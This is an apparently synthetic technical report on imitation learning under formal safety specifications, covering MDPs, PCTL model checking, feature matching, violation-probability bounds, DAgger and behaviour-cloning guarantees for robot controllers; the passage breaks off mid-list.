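# Imitation learning under formal safety specifications: combining closeness to the expert with proven safety, and where the guarantees fail

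## Imitation learning, safety specifications and model checking

Imitation learning trains a controller from recordings of an expert, human or machine, doing a task such as driving a car or balancing a pole. The controller should behave in much the same way as the expert. The approach suits tasks that people can perform but cannot easily score. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of highway driving, where a driver trades off speed, following distance, choice of lane and distance from pedestrians. Abbeel and Ng could both drive competently, but they doubted that they could specify how much weight to give each factor.

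A safety specification is a requirement written in a formal logic, precise enough for a computer to check. For example, it might require that a robot's probability of entering a forbidden area within 64 steps be at most 20%. Formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves such statements about systems, was first developed for software and hardware and later applied to robotics. This report concerns controllers that must both resemble an expert and provably meet a specification. Imitation learning and formal verification both use the Markov decision process as a mathematical model.

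### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and, for every state and action, the probability of each possible next state. It also has a starting state, or a probability for each possible starting state. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, gives step t the weight γᵗ, so later steps count for less. With γ = 0.99, a step one hundred steps ahead has about 0.37 times the weight of the present one. Most uses of MDPs add a reward for each state, but an imitation learner does not receive this reward.

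A policy π assigns each state either an action or a probability for each action. Fixing the policy removes the choice of action from the MDP and leaves a Markov chain, which has only states and the probabilities of moving between them.

Two summaries of a policy's behaviour recur in this literature. The finer one is the occupancy measure, which records how often, in expectation and after discounting, the policy visits each state and takes each action there:

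ρ(s, a) = π(a | s) · Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s)

Here P(sₜ = s) is the probability that the policy is in state s at step t. Suppose a car is certain to be at a junction at steps 0 and 2 and at no other time, always brakes there, and γ = 0.9. The occupancy of "junction, brake" is then 1 + 0.81 = 1.81. The policy's expected discounted cost is the sum, over all states and actions, of each pair's occupancy times its cost. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) builds on the result that each valid occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy. A learner that exactly matched the expert's occupancy measure would therefore copy the expert, at least in the states the expert visits.

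The coarser summary uses features. A designer chooses k of them, each a number between 0 and 1 that describes a state, such as "in the right lane" or "in collision", and collects them in a vector φ(s). The feature expectations of a policy are the expected discounted sums of these features:

μ(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ) ]

A policy's feature expectations form a vector of k numbers, however many states the MDP has. But two quite different policies can have the same feature expectations if the features don't capture how the policies differ. Zhou and Li (2017), in *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning*, call a policy ε-close to the expert when the Euclidean distance between their vectors is at most ε. How strict a given ε is depends on γ. At γ = 0.99, the expectation of a single feature can be as large as 100, and Zhou and Li set ε to 10 in their experiments.

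### Three ways to imitate

Behaviour cloning treats imitation as supervised learning. A classifier or neural network learns to predict the expert's action from each recorded state. This requires neither a model of the environment nor interaction with it. But small mistakes lead the policy into states missing from the recordings, where it makes more mistakes. A later section gives bounds on this error.

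Apprenticeship learning by feature matching compares whole runs instead of single decisions. It searches for a policy whose feature expectations are close to the expert's, and it usually needs a model or simulator for trying out policies.

Ho and Ermon's generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains a discriminator network to distinguish the learner's state-action pairs from the expert's, while the policy learns to produce pairs that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. When the discriminator can do no better than chance, the learner's and expert's occupancy measures match, so the method needs no hand-chosen features.

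### Abbeel and Ng's algorithm

Several of the safe methods build on feature matching. Abbeel and Ng assume that the expert is trying to maximise an unknown reward, and that this reward is a weighted sum of the features, R(s) = w · φ(s), with weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. The value of a policy π is then w · μ(π), so the values of two policies differ by at most the distance between their feature expectations, whatever the true weights are. A learner whose feature expectations are within ε of the expert's therefore loses at most ε of reward, even if the reward remains unknown.

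The search for such a policy runs as follows.

1. Estimate the expert's feature expectations by averaging over the recorded runs. Pick any policy to start with and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights w, a vector of length at most 1, under which the expert most outperforms the best of the policies found so far. The size of that lead is the margin.
3. If the margin is at most ε, stop.
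4. Otherwise compute the optimal policy for the reward w · φ(s), add it to the collection, and return to step 2.

Each policy is a point in a space of k dimensions. Step 2 finds the direction in which the expert's point is furthest from the region spanned by the known policies. A support vector machine uses the same computation to separate two classes of data. Step 4 then adds the policy whose point lies furthest in that direction, so the region extends towards the expert's point with each round.

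When the algorithm stops, it returns the whole collection of policies, none of which is guaranteed to be ε-close to the expert. A designer can inspect the policies and choose one, or mix them by having the controller draw one at random before the first step and follow it to the end of the run. The mixture's feature expectations are the average of its members' feature expectations, weighted by the probability of drawing each policy. With the right probabilities, the mixture is within ε of the expert.

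Abbeel and Ng prove that the loop ends after a number of rounds of order k / ((1 − γ)²ε²) · log(k / ((1 − γ)ε)). They also prove how many demonstrations are enough. To be within ε of the expert's reward with probability at least 1 − δ, it suffices to record

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · ln(2k / δ)

runs. With ten features, 95% confidence and a tolerance of one tenth of the largest possible return, that comes to about 12,000 demonstrations. The bound is a worst case, and practice can be far kinder: in a driving simulator the authors gave the algorithm a single two-minute recording of each driving style, and it reproduced every style, as far as they could judge by eye and from the features.

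Some of those styles were deliberately dangerous. In the "nice" style, the demonstrator avoided all collisions, and the learned policy's value for the collision feature was 0.0001, compared with the demonstrator's zero. In the "nasty" style, the demonstrator hit as many cars as possible, which gave it a value of 0.1167, and the learned policy's value was 0.1332. Nothing in the algorithm favored either style, because its only input was a target to match.

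### From an English sentence to a formula

A preference for safety has to come from somewhere else, and in this literature it often comes as a sentence like this: "The probability of reaching an unsafe state within 64 steps is at most 20%." Zhou and Li use requirements of this form for a simulated agent crossing an eight-by-eight grid. In probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) the sentence becomes

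P≤0.2 [ true U≤64 unsafe ]

The label "unsafe" is true in some states and false in the rest. The operator U≤64 means "until, within 64 steps". Its right side must become true within 64 steps, and its left side must hold at every step before that. Here the left side is "true", which always holds, so the part in brackets is satisfied by any run that reaches an unsafe state within 64 steps. The operator P≤0.2 requires the total probability of such runs from the starting state to be at most 0.2. This total is the policy's violation probability.

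Translating a safety requirement into a formula involves decisions that a writer can skip in English. In another of Zhou and Li's tasks, a cart balances a pole, and a manoeuvre is unsafe if the pole tilts by more than 20° while the cart is more than 0.3 from the centre. The formula counts this as unsafe only when the tilt and the cart are both to the left or both to the right. Every other combination counts as safe, including a pole that tilts left on a cart to the right of the centre, which the English description covers on a plain reading.

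*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) defines two other logics that later sections use. Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes single runs with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". It has no probability operator, so any probability threshold must be set outside the formula. Signal temporal logic (STL) applies the same operators to real-valued quantities over intervals of continuous time. It also gives each run a score, called robustness, for how clearly the run satisfies or violates the formula.

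### How a model checker computes a probability

Probabilistic model checking uses algorithms to determine whether a probabilistic model meets a specification. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) dates the first algorithms to the 1980s, when the main aim was to prove randomised programs correct, and describes a more recent shift towards using the same tools to construct policies for robots.

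A chain with three states is enough to show the method. A delivery robot is in an aisle. At each step it reaches its dock with probability 0.2, falls down the stairs with probability 0.1, and otherwise remains in the aisle. The dock and the stairs both end the run. Let x be the probability that the robot, now in the aisle, ever falls. Either it falls at once, or it stays where it is and faces the same prospects again:

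x = 0.1 + 0.7x

The solution is x = 1/3. A larger chain gives one equation of this kind for each state, and the model checker solves them together. Kwiatkowska and Parker, in *Advances in Probabilistic Model Checking*, describe a first pass that searches the graph of transitions for states whose probability is exactly 0 or 1, so that rounding errors cannot affect those values. The running time grows polynomially with the number of states. It grows linearly with the length of a PCTL formula but exponentially with the length of an LTL formula.

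With a deadline, the equation becomes a recursion. The probability of a fall within one step is 0.1. Within two steps it is 0.1 + 0.7 · 0.1 = 0.17, and within three it is 0.1 + 0.7 · 0.17 = 0.219. The robot therefore meets the specification "at most 20% within two steps" but violates "at most 20% within three".

Evidence for the second result usually requires more than one run. In ordinary model checking, one bad run refutes a claim that bad runs never happen, but a single run rarely refutes a claim about probability. Han, Katoen and Damman (2009), in *Counterexample Generation in Probabilistic Model Checking*, define a counterexample as a set of finite runs that all break the requirement and whose total probability exceeds the bound. The robot's counterexample consists of three runs: it falls at once (0.1), after waiting one step (0.07), or after waiting two (0.049). Their total probability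 is 0.219, and removing any one of them brings it below the bound of 0.2.

Ábrahám, Becker and colleagues (2014) point out in *Counterexample Generation for Discrete-Time Markov Models* that model checking does not produce such a set as a by-product, so finding one requires separate algorithms. The sets can also be enormous. Han and colleagues found that the number of runs can grow doubly exponentially with the parameters of one protocol that networked computers use to elect a leader. Counterexamples are still useful for imitation because a learner can treat them as examples of what to avoid. A later section describes a method that does this.

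Suppose the robot also has a second, slower way of moving, with probability 0.02 of falling and 0.08 of reaching the dock at each step. If it always moves slowly, its probability of ever falling is 0.02 / 0.10 = 0.2. A model checker can search over all policies for the lowest violation probability, which here is 0.2, so no imitation method could bring this robot's probability of falling below 15%. This probability also depends on how a policy randomises. If the robot tosses a fair coin at every step to choose between fast and slow, it falls with probability 0.3. If it tosses the coin once at the start, as in Abbeel and Ng's mixtures, the probability is about 0.27.

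### What "formal guarantee" means

A formal guarantee is a theorem about a stated model, a stated specification and stated assumptions. It covers every run of the model, which makes it stronger than any number of successful tests. Manganaris and colleagues contrast it with falsification, the search for an input that makes a system fail, which can prove that a system is unsafe but cannot prove that it is safe. The guarantee applies to the real world only as far as the model is accurate.

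The model is often the weakest part of the guarantee. In the model, the slow robot exactly meets a 20% limit on falls. If the true chance of a fall at each step is 0.03 rather than 0.02, and the chance of reaching the dock is unchanged, the robot falls in 27% of runs, even though the proof is correct for the model. In Zhou and Li's cart-and-pole task, the learner did not know the true dynamics, so they built the MDP from sampled data, and the violation probabilities they computed apply to that MDP.

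Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, use a children's board game to show how much small errors in a model can affect the result. With a fair die, the best policy wins with probability 0.63. They then let the probability of each face lie anywhere between 5/36 and 7/36. The best achievable probability of winning ranges from 0.43, if the die is as unfavourable as the intervals permit, to 0.80, if it is as favourable as they permit. The lower figure is also a guarantee, and a more useful one for somebody who does not trust the die, because it holds for every die in the range.

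The specification also limits what the guarantee covers. A proof about the first 64 steps does not cover later steps, and it does not rule out hazards that nobody labelled "unsafe".

Abbeel and Ng's result on demonstrations is a formal guarantee in the same sense. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of the chosen features and that the learner can compute optimal policies, and it holds with probability 1 − δ over the recordings. If the features capture the reward only approximately, the loss grows in proportion to the error. But the guarantee covers only expected reward relative to the expert's, so a limit on the probability of a collision needs a separate proof.

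## Why matching the expert and meeting the specification are different goals

Zhou and Li combine the two requirements in a problem they call safety-aware apprenticeship learning. Given an MDP without a reward, a set of expert demonstrations and a PCTL specification, the task is to find a policy that satisfies the specification and is ε-close to the expert. Such a policy may not exist, since a perfect copy of an expert who breaks the specification breaks it too. Zhou and Li therefore treat the specification as binding and relax the closeness requirement, looking for a safe policy that performs as much like the expert as possible.

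Closeness to the expert sometimes guarantees safety, which makes a separate safety condition redundant. A very small task is enough to show when this happens.

### The two-corridor example

A robot starts at step 0 in front of two corridors, one safe and one hazardous. At step 1 it is in one of them, and at step 2 it reaches the goal, where the run ends. The robot's only choice is which corridor to take, so its policy is a single number q, the probability of taking the hazardous one. The specification is an upper limit on q, and the discount factor is 0.9.

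Suppose the designer uses one feature, "goal reached", which is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. Every policy reaches the goal at step 2, so all policies have a feature expectation of 0.9² = 0.81, and the distance between any two is zero. A policy that always takes the hazardous corridor therefore perfectly matches an expert that never takes it. More demonstrations would not help, because they would all have the same feature values.

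Now the designer adds a second feature, which is 1 in the hazardous corridor. The robot can only be there at step 1, so the expectation of this feature is 0.9q. The distance from an expert that never enters the hazard is also 0.9q, and every ε-close policy has q ≤ ε / 0.9. For a 5% limit, an ε of 0.045 is small enough.

If the hazard is one of the features, the learner copies the expert's level of risk, high or low, as it did with the "nasty" driving style in Abbeel and Ng's simulator. A robot that exactly matches an expert with q = 0.5 also has q = 0.5. A later section gives the policy closest to such an expert that meets a stricter limit.

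### A bound on the violation probability

The same reasoning works in any MDP where a linear function of the features identifies the unsafe states. Let u(s) be 1 in unsafe states and 0 in all others, and assume that some weights w give u(s) = w · φ(s) in every state. The specification limits the probability of reaching an unsafe state within T steps.

1. A run that breaks the specification visits an unsafe state at least once by step T. The violation probability is therefore at most the expected number of unsafe visits up to step T.
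2. Discounting gives each of those visits a weight of at least γᵀ. Their expected number is therefore at most γ⁻ᵀ times the expected discounted number of unsafe visits.
3. Because u(s) = w · φ(s), the expected discounted number of unsafe visits is w · μ(π).
4. If π is ε-close to the expert, w · μ(π) exceeds the expert's value w · μ_E by at most ‖w‖ε, where ‖w‖ is the length of w.

Together these steps give

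P(unsafe within T steps) ≤ γ⁻ᵀ (w · μ_E + ‖w‖ε)

In the two-corridor example, the hazard can occur only at step 1, so T = 1 is enough. The formula again gives q ≤ ε / 0.9. In larger tasks the bound is usually looser, because it counts repeated visits and visits after the deadline.

The first term in the brackets depends only on the expert. Steps 1 to 3 also apply to the expert's policy, so γ⁻ᵀ w · μ_E is at least the expert's violation probability. Closeness alone therefore cannot certify a limit below that probability.

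The second term determines how small ε has to be. With γ = 0.99 and a deadline of 64 steps, as in Zhou and Li's grid world, the factor γ⁻ᵀ is about 1.90. If w has length 1 and the expert never visits an unsafe state, a 5% limit requires an ε of at most about 0.026. Zhou and Li use an ε of 10, for which the formula gives an upper limit of 19. This guarantees nothing, since a probability can't exceed 1.

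A tolerance of 10 is also loose in practice. The grid world has four features, each between 0 and 1, so visiting a different cell at one step changes the discounted sum of features by a vector of length at most 2. Two policies that visit the same cells at all but five steps of every run are therefore within 10 of each other, even if one spends those five steps in unsafe cells.

Under Abbeel and Ng's theorem on the number of demonstrations, tightening ε to 0.026 requires about 590 million runs with four features and 95% confidence. That is a worst-case figure, but it grows with 1/ε², which suggests that establishing a small violation probability through feature matching takes many demonstrations.

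### Hazards that the features miss

If no weighted sum of the features equals the hazard indicator, closeness to the expert does not by itself bound the hazard. For example, in the two-corridor example with only the goal feature, the distance is zero for every q from 0 to 1.

*Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) gives another example, in which five cells in a row have rewards of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 from left to right. The learner's only feature is whether it is in the middle cell. The expert moves to the right end and then alternates between the last two cells, which earns 0.75 per step on average. The mirror-image policy moves to the left end and loses 0.75 per step on average. Both policies have the same feature expectation, so a learner that matches it perfectly may learn either policy.

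Haug and colleagues also measure how much harm a missing feature can do. They define the teaching risk ρ as the length of the part of the true reward's weight vector that the learner's features leave out, on a scale from 0 to 1. They prove that the learner's true performance differs from the expert's by less than

ε / σ + ρ · D

Here σ measures how much the learner's features shrink the differences they capture, and D is the largest distance between the true feature expectations of any two policies. This result applies to safety if we use the hazard indicator as the reward. In the two-corridor example with only the goal feature, the hazard is missing entirely, so ρ = 1, and D = 0.9. Even with a perfect match, the discounted hazard can differ by 0.9, and the policy with q = 1 reaches that value.

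Features that almost express the hazard are not much better. As with Abbeel and Ng's rewards, the loss is proportional to the error, but the constant matters for a violation probability. If the weighted sum of features is off by up to η in every state, the error in the discounted sum can reach η / (1 − γ). At γ = 0.99 and 64 steps, this can add as much as 190η to the bound, so an error of 0.0003 per state is enough to use up a 5% limit.

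### The grid world

Zhou and Li's grid world shows how large the gap can be. An agent starts in the upper-left corner of an eight-by-eight grid and has to reach the lower-right corner. At each step it chooses to stay or move to an adjacent cell, but with a 20% chance it moves at random instead. Some cells are unsafe. The four features depend on the distance from four cells, the two with the highest reward and the two with the lowest.

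The expert follows the optimal policy for the true reward, and a model checker computes a 24.6% probability that it enters an unsafe cell within 64 steps. Zhou and Li ran Abbeel and Ng's algorithm on 10,000 demonstrations from this expert, all of which reached the goal without entering an unsafe cell. The learned policy enters an unsafe cell with probability 82.6%.

| Policy | Probability of entering an unsafe cell within 64 steps |
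|---|---|
| Expert | 24.6% |
| Unconstrained imitation of 10,000 safe runs | 82.6% |
| Constrained imitation, limit 20% | 19.0% |
| Constrained imitation, limit 5% | 4.2% |

The algorithm inferred a reward that was high at the goal but nearly the same in the unsafe cells as in their neighbours, so the best route under this reward ran through the unsafe cells. Zhou and Li's own algorithm, which uses a model checker during learning, inferred a reward that was low in the unsafe cells. Its policies met both limits, although the expert met neither. Zhou and Li also point out that somebody may set or tighten the limit after learning ends, in which case even a faithful copy of a once-acceptable expert fails.

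The experiment uses one small grid, with unsafe cells and features that the authors chose. It shows that unconstrained imitation can be far less safe than the expert it imitates, but not how often this happens.

### Demonstrations selected for safety

An expert that enters an unsafe cell in 24.6% of its runs produced 10,000 demonstrations without a violation. The probability of this in a random sample of its runs is around 10⁻¹²²⁶, so the demonstrations must have been selected, and their averages describe only the expert's safe runs. Zhou and Li note that human demonstrators make the same selection because they tend to show only successes.

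Selecting which demonstrations to keep can make a learner safer. In the two-corridor example, for an expert with q = 0.25, discarding every run through the hazardous corridor lowers the expectation of the hazard feature from 0.225 to 0. A learner that matches the remaining runs always takes the safe corridor. Selection works here because the expert's choice of corridor caused every violation.

The outcome is different when chance causes the violations. Imagine an expert who always walks along a ledge and slips off in a quarter of the runs. In the selected runs, the expert walks along the ledge and never slips. A learner that copies the expert's actions still slips a quarter of the time. No policy can reproduce the statistics of the selected runs, because no policy can prevent slips on the ledge.

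Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, demonstrate the problem with a gambling task. The recorded player picks one of three actions with equal probability. One action always pays 1, and the other two are gambles. Among the runs that ended with a payment of 1, two thirds used the sure action and one third used a gamble that loses 2.5 on average. A policy cloned from those runs gambles a third of the time and loses 0.17 per run on average, however much data it is trained on. Paster and colleagues prove that a cloned policy reliably achieves the selected outcome only if, after any sequence of states and actions, the next state has the same probabilities in the selected runs as in all runs. Zhou and Li's grid does not meet this condition, since some runs were safe only because the random moves happened to miss the unsafe cells.

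Still, selection does not account for the jump from 24.6% to 82.6%. Russo (2026) proves in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* that exact cloning of successful runs never lowers the probability of success. How much it helps depends on how strongly the expert's random choice of action affects the outcome. In the two-corridor example with q = 0.25, the choice alone determines whether a run is safe, so cloning the safe runs raises the probability of a safe run from 0.75 to 1. If the expert instead picks with equal probability between two actions that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, cloning its successes raises the probability of success only from 0.5 to 0.50005. If the expert always takes the same action in the same state, cloning its successes reproduces the expert's policy.

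Zhou and Li consider only policies of this last kind, so an exact clone of their expert's safe runs would have entered an unsafe cell 24.6% of the time. The rest of the increase must come from how apprenticeship learning used the runs. It condensed them into four averages and then optimised a reward inferred from those averages.

### Counting visits and comparing whole runs

The occupancy measure requires no choice of features, because it includes visits to every state, including the unsafe ones. The violation probability is at most γ⁻ᵀ times the total occupancy of the unsafe states (steps 1 and 2 of the derivation above). A learner that closely matches the expert's occupancy of those states therefore has nearly the same upper bound on its violation probability as the expert.

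An occupancy measure gives the average number of visits to each state, which doesn't determine how many runs violate the specification. An average of 0.1 unsafe visits per run can mean one visit in 10% of runs or ten visits in 1% of runs. Reinforcement learning has safety limits of both kinds, on visits and on runs. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists a cap on expected cumulative cost among the most popular formulations. The designer assigns a cost to each state and action and limits the expected discounted sum.

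*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, with the right costs, a cap on expected total cost also limits the probability of a violation. Let p be the allowed probability over steps 0 to T. Each step in an unsafe state has a cost of 1 − p/(T + 1), and each step in a safe state has a cost of −p/(T + 1). Without discounting, the total cost of a run is its number of unsafe steps minus p. If the expected total is at most 0, the expected number of unsafe steps is at most p, and so is the violation probability. Discounting introduces an error that vanishes as γ approaches 1. However, a policy can meet the probability limit and still exceed the cap. For example, a policy that takes ten unsafe steps in 1% of its runs and none in the rest meets a 5% limit on violations, but its expected number of unsafe steps is 0.1, twice what the cap permits.

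The two kinds of limit agree if a run can incur the cost only once, for instance because the run ends at the first unsafe state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) proves that the expected discounted cost is then the probability of a violation before a random deadline, which passes with probability 1 − γ after each step. In the two-corridor example, the robot reaches step 1 before the deadline with probability 0.9, so the hazard feature's expectation is 0.9q.

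A stricter measure of closeness compares the probabilities of whole runs. The total variation distance between two policies is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of runs. The runs that break a specification are one such set, so the learner's violation probability exceeds the expert's by at most this distance. This bound requires no choice of features and has no factor of γ⁻ᵀ, and it holds for any requirement on runs, including one written in LTL.

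| Measure of closeness | Two-corridor distance from an expert with q = 0 | Upper bound on the violation probability |
|---|---|---|
| Feature expectations that cannot express the hazard | 0 | none |
| Feature expectations that can express it | 0.9q | γ⁻ᵀ (w · μ_E + ‖w‖ε) |
| Occupancy of the unsafe states | 0.9q | γ⁻ᵀ times the learner's unsafe occupancy |
| Probabilities of whole runs (total variation) | q | expert's violation probability plus the distance |

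Behaviour cloning can also achieve closeness over whole runs. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, use a related measure, the Hellinger distance. For an expert that never randomises, they prove that the learner's expected total payoff falls short of the expert's by at most 4R times the squared distance, where payoffs range from 0 to R. Setting the payoff to 1 for a safe run and 0 for an unsafe one turns this into a bound on the violation probability. The bound can be loose, and in the two-corridor example it is about 20% for a learner with q = 0.05.

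*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) recalls that bounds of this type are tight up to constant factors, so for any two policies, some reward makes the difference in performance about as large as the bound permits. A learner that must do well under an unknown reward therefore needs to learn the expert's distribution over runs. Meeting a known specification requires much less. For example, if the expert takes each corridor half of the time and the learner always takes the safe one, the learner is safe even though the total variation distance is 0.5.

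### Safe policies that fail at the task

Performance is a poor guide to safety. In *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, Cao and Borrelli (2026) trained neural networks to drive a simulated racing car. Unconstrained imitation broke the limits in 15% of episodes. A network trained with the constraints had the same lap time but broke the limits in 1% of episodes.

An agent can just as easily be safe and perform badly. Zhou and Li point out that an agent in the grid world can satisfy the specification by staying in its starting cell. For their cart-and-pole task, they used a model checker to compute the safest possible policy, which had a violation probability of 0.0% but kept the pole up for an average of only 8 steps. Unconstrained apprenticeship learning kept it up for 165 steps, with a violation probability of 49.1%. The safest policy let the pole fall, because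 a tilted pole counts as unsafe only when the cart is also far from the centre. In a third task, where a car has to climb out of a valley without speeding near the top, the safest policy left the car at the bottom.

Copying a cautious expert can have a similar effect. *DexDICE* (Seo, Shyn and colleagues, 2026) used two sets of demonstrations, one from high-performing experts that might be unsafe and one from safe experts that might be slow. Cloning ten of the high-performing runs kept the average cost within its limit on only 5 of 38 simulated tasks. On the nine driving tasks among them, the clones scored 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1 but met the limit on only one. A method that also matched the distribution of the safe runs met the limit on all nine but scored 0.33.

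Matching a distribution means copying how often the safe expert does each thing, so the policy also copies the expert's slowness. Seo and colleagues' method only requires the policy to keep to states and actions that occur in the safe runs, at any frequency. On the nine driving tasks, it scored 0.50 and met the limit on seven. This assumes that every state and action in the safe runs is safe.

They repeated the comparison on a wheeled robot, with ten fast and ten cautious runs by a human operator. A policy cloned from the cautious runs alone took 36 seconds to reach the goal, while the other methods took about 16 seconds. It was also unsafe, spending 3.8% of its time too close to an obstacle and reaching the goal without a collision in only eight of ten trials. Seo and colleagues' method had no violations in ten trials, which is encouraging but still compatible with a violation rate of up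 to 26% at 95% confidence.

A designer can rule out policies that do nothing by adding the task to the specification, for example by requiring the agent to reach the goal within 64 steps with probability at least 90%:

P≥0.9 [ true U≤64 goal ]

This works when the goal is as easy to define as a corner of a grid, but it helps less with highway driving, which has no such easily defined goal.

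## What imitation without a safety constraint can guarantee

If an expert almost never breaks the specification and a learner almost always does what the expert would do, the learner should rarely break it either. A designer who could rely on this would need neither a model of the environment nor a formula expressing the specification, because the learner would become safe by imitating the demonstrations. The argument has a short proof when the set of actions is finite.

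### The coupling bound

Suppose that the learner's action differs from the expert's with probability ε per step, averaged over the states the expert visits in a run of T steps. A coupling runs the two policies side by side from the same starting state and gives them the same random transitions as long as they choose the same actions, so they also reach the same states.

1. Until the first disagreement, the learner is in the same state as the expert.
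2. The probability that the first disagreement comes at step t is therefore at most the probability that the learner would disagree at step t of the expert's own run.
3. Added up over all T steps, the probability of any disagreement is at most Tε.
4. A run without a disagreement is identical to the expert's run, so it breaks the specification only if the expert's run does.

This gives

P(learner violates) ≤ P(expert violates) + Tε

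With a per-step error rate of ε = 0.001 and a horizon of T = 200 steps, imitation adds at most 0.2 to the violation probability. This bound can be nearly exact. If the learner has an independent 0.1% chance of a mistake at each step and every mistake is fatal, it fails in 18.1% of runs. Certifying a 5% limit over 200 steps requires the learner to get at most one action in 4,000 wrong, even if the expert never fails.

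If the policies randomise, ε is the average total variation distance between their action probabilities.

### Accumulated cost and querying the expert

The better-known bound on imitation error grows with the square of the number of steps. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) bounds the total cost of a run rather than the probability of a single event. If each step can cost up to 1, a mistake early in the run can cost up to 1 at every later step, so the learner's expected cost can exceed the expert's by up to T²ε. With the same numbers as before, that excess is 40, out of a maximum total cost of 200. The safety bound has one fewer factor of T because a violation counts only once, however long the learner then remains unsafe.

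Errors do compound in practice. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a sequence-prediction task in which each output depends on the one before. A predictor that errs once in 1,000 times when the previous output is correct makes about 18 mistakes in 200 steps when it relies on its own outputs, compared with the 0.2 expected without compounding.

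Their remedy, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), collects training data in the states that the learner itself reaches:

1. Train a policy on the expert's runs.
2. Run that policy, and ask the expert what it would have done in each state along the way.
3. Add the answers to all the earlier data, retrain, and return to step 2.

Ross and colleagues prove that a policy with error rate ε on its own states has a total loss at most uTε higher than the expert's, where u is the largest extra loss from one wrong action if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When the loss is 1 for the first safety violation and 0 for everything else, u is the most by which one wrong action can raise the probability of a violation. If the expert can nearly always prevent a violation after a wrong action, so that u = 0.1, the 0.2 in the earlier example falls to 0.02. If one wrong action can make a violation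 unavoidable, u = 1 and querying the expert does not improve the bound.

DAgger's theorem also allows the cost to exceed the bound by a constant, even after a number of training rounds roughly proportional to uT. That constant hardly matters when the cost can reach 200, but it can make a bound on a probability useless, so a safety guarantee requires more rounds.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in a racing game on a track that floats in space, where a kart can fall off at any point. Ordinary imitation of a human driver did not improve with more data, because the recorded laps were all much alike and did not show how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the kart never fell off after 15 rounds of one lap each. The learner drove every training lap after the first, so it could fall while learning, which is harmless in a game that puts the kart back on the track but not in a real car.

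### How many demonstrations are enough

The coupling bound seems to imply that long tasks need more accurate imitation and hence more demonstrations. Foster and colleagues show that this is not always so. They analyse behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, which selects the policy that gives the recorded actions the highest probability. Instead of adding up errors step by step, they bound the probability that a run contains any disagreement at all. For an expert that never randomises, with probability at least 1 − δ, cloning adds at most

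8 ln(2|Π| / δ) / n

to the violation probability. Here n is the number of recorded runs and |Π| is the number of policies from which the learner chooses. The length of the task does not appear. With a million candidate policies and 95% confidence, about 2,800 runs are enough to keep the increase below 5 percentage points, whether a run lasts 20 steps or 2,000.

This result assumes that the expert's policy is among the candidates. If no candidate matches the expert exactly, the guarantee for ordinary cloning multiplies the mismatch by T again. The result also assumes that the number of candidates does not grow with T, but it does grow if the learner fits a separate rule for every step.

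When the expert randomises, the error generally shrinks only as 1/√n. But the 1/√n term is proportional to the standard deviation of the payoff. If the payoff is 1 for a safe run and 0 for an unsafe one, that standard deviation is small when the expert is nearly always safe. For an expert that fails in 0.1% of runs, it is about 0.03. Randomisation therefore weakens the safety guarantee only slightly, even when it makes other aspects of the expert's performance hard to match.

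Foster and colleagues also prove that, under their assumptions, no method that queries the expert improves on cloning for every set of candidate policies. Querying the expert can still help a great deal in particular cases. In one two-step task they construct, the expert's first action is very hard to predict, but the second action can correct any mistake in the first. DAgger learns the correction in only a few episodes, while cloning needs a number of demonstrations that grows with the complexity of the first action.

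Methods that match visit frequencies, such as GAIL, have a different weakness. *Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation* (Swamy, Rajaraman et al., 2022) describes an expert that always takes the same action and lands in one of two states with equal probability. In 100 recorded runs, chance typically moves each state's frequency about 5 percentage points away from 50%. Cloning copies the expert's action regardless of this imbalance. A learner that matches frequencies may take a different action to reproduce it, and if the state overrepresented in the recordings is hazardous, the learner enters it more often than the expert does.

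Frequency matching does better than cloning in states missing from the recordings, because it favours actions that lead back to familiar states, while a clone has no examples to copy. Swamy and colleagues combine the two approaches by running the cloned policy in a simulator, using those runs to improve the frequency estimates wherever the clone is reliable, and matching the improved estimates. With N demonstrations of T steps and separate rules for each step, the worst-case loss of reward scales as T²/N for cloning, T/√N for matching and T^1.5/N for the combination.

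### An imitator that asks when it is unsure

A cloned policy acts even where it has little idea what the expert would do. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, describe an imitator that hands such decisions back to the expert, whom they call the demonstrator. It starts with a list of possible models of the demonstrator and a prior probability for each. The list can be infinite, but it must be countable. At every step, the imitator does the following:

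1. Update the probability of each model by Bayes' rule, using only the actions that the demonstrator chose.
2. Rank the models by probability. Keep every model whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all the models ranked above it.
3. Give each action the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives it.
4. These minimum probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, ask the demonstrator to choose.

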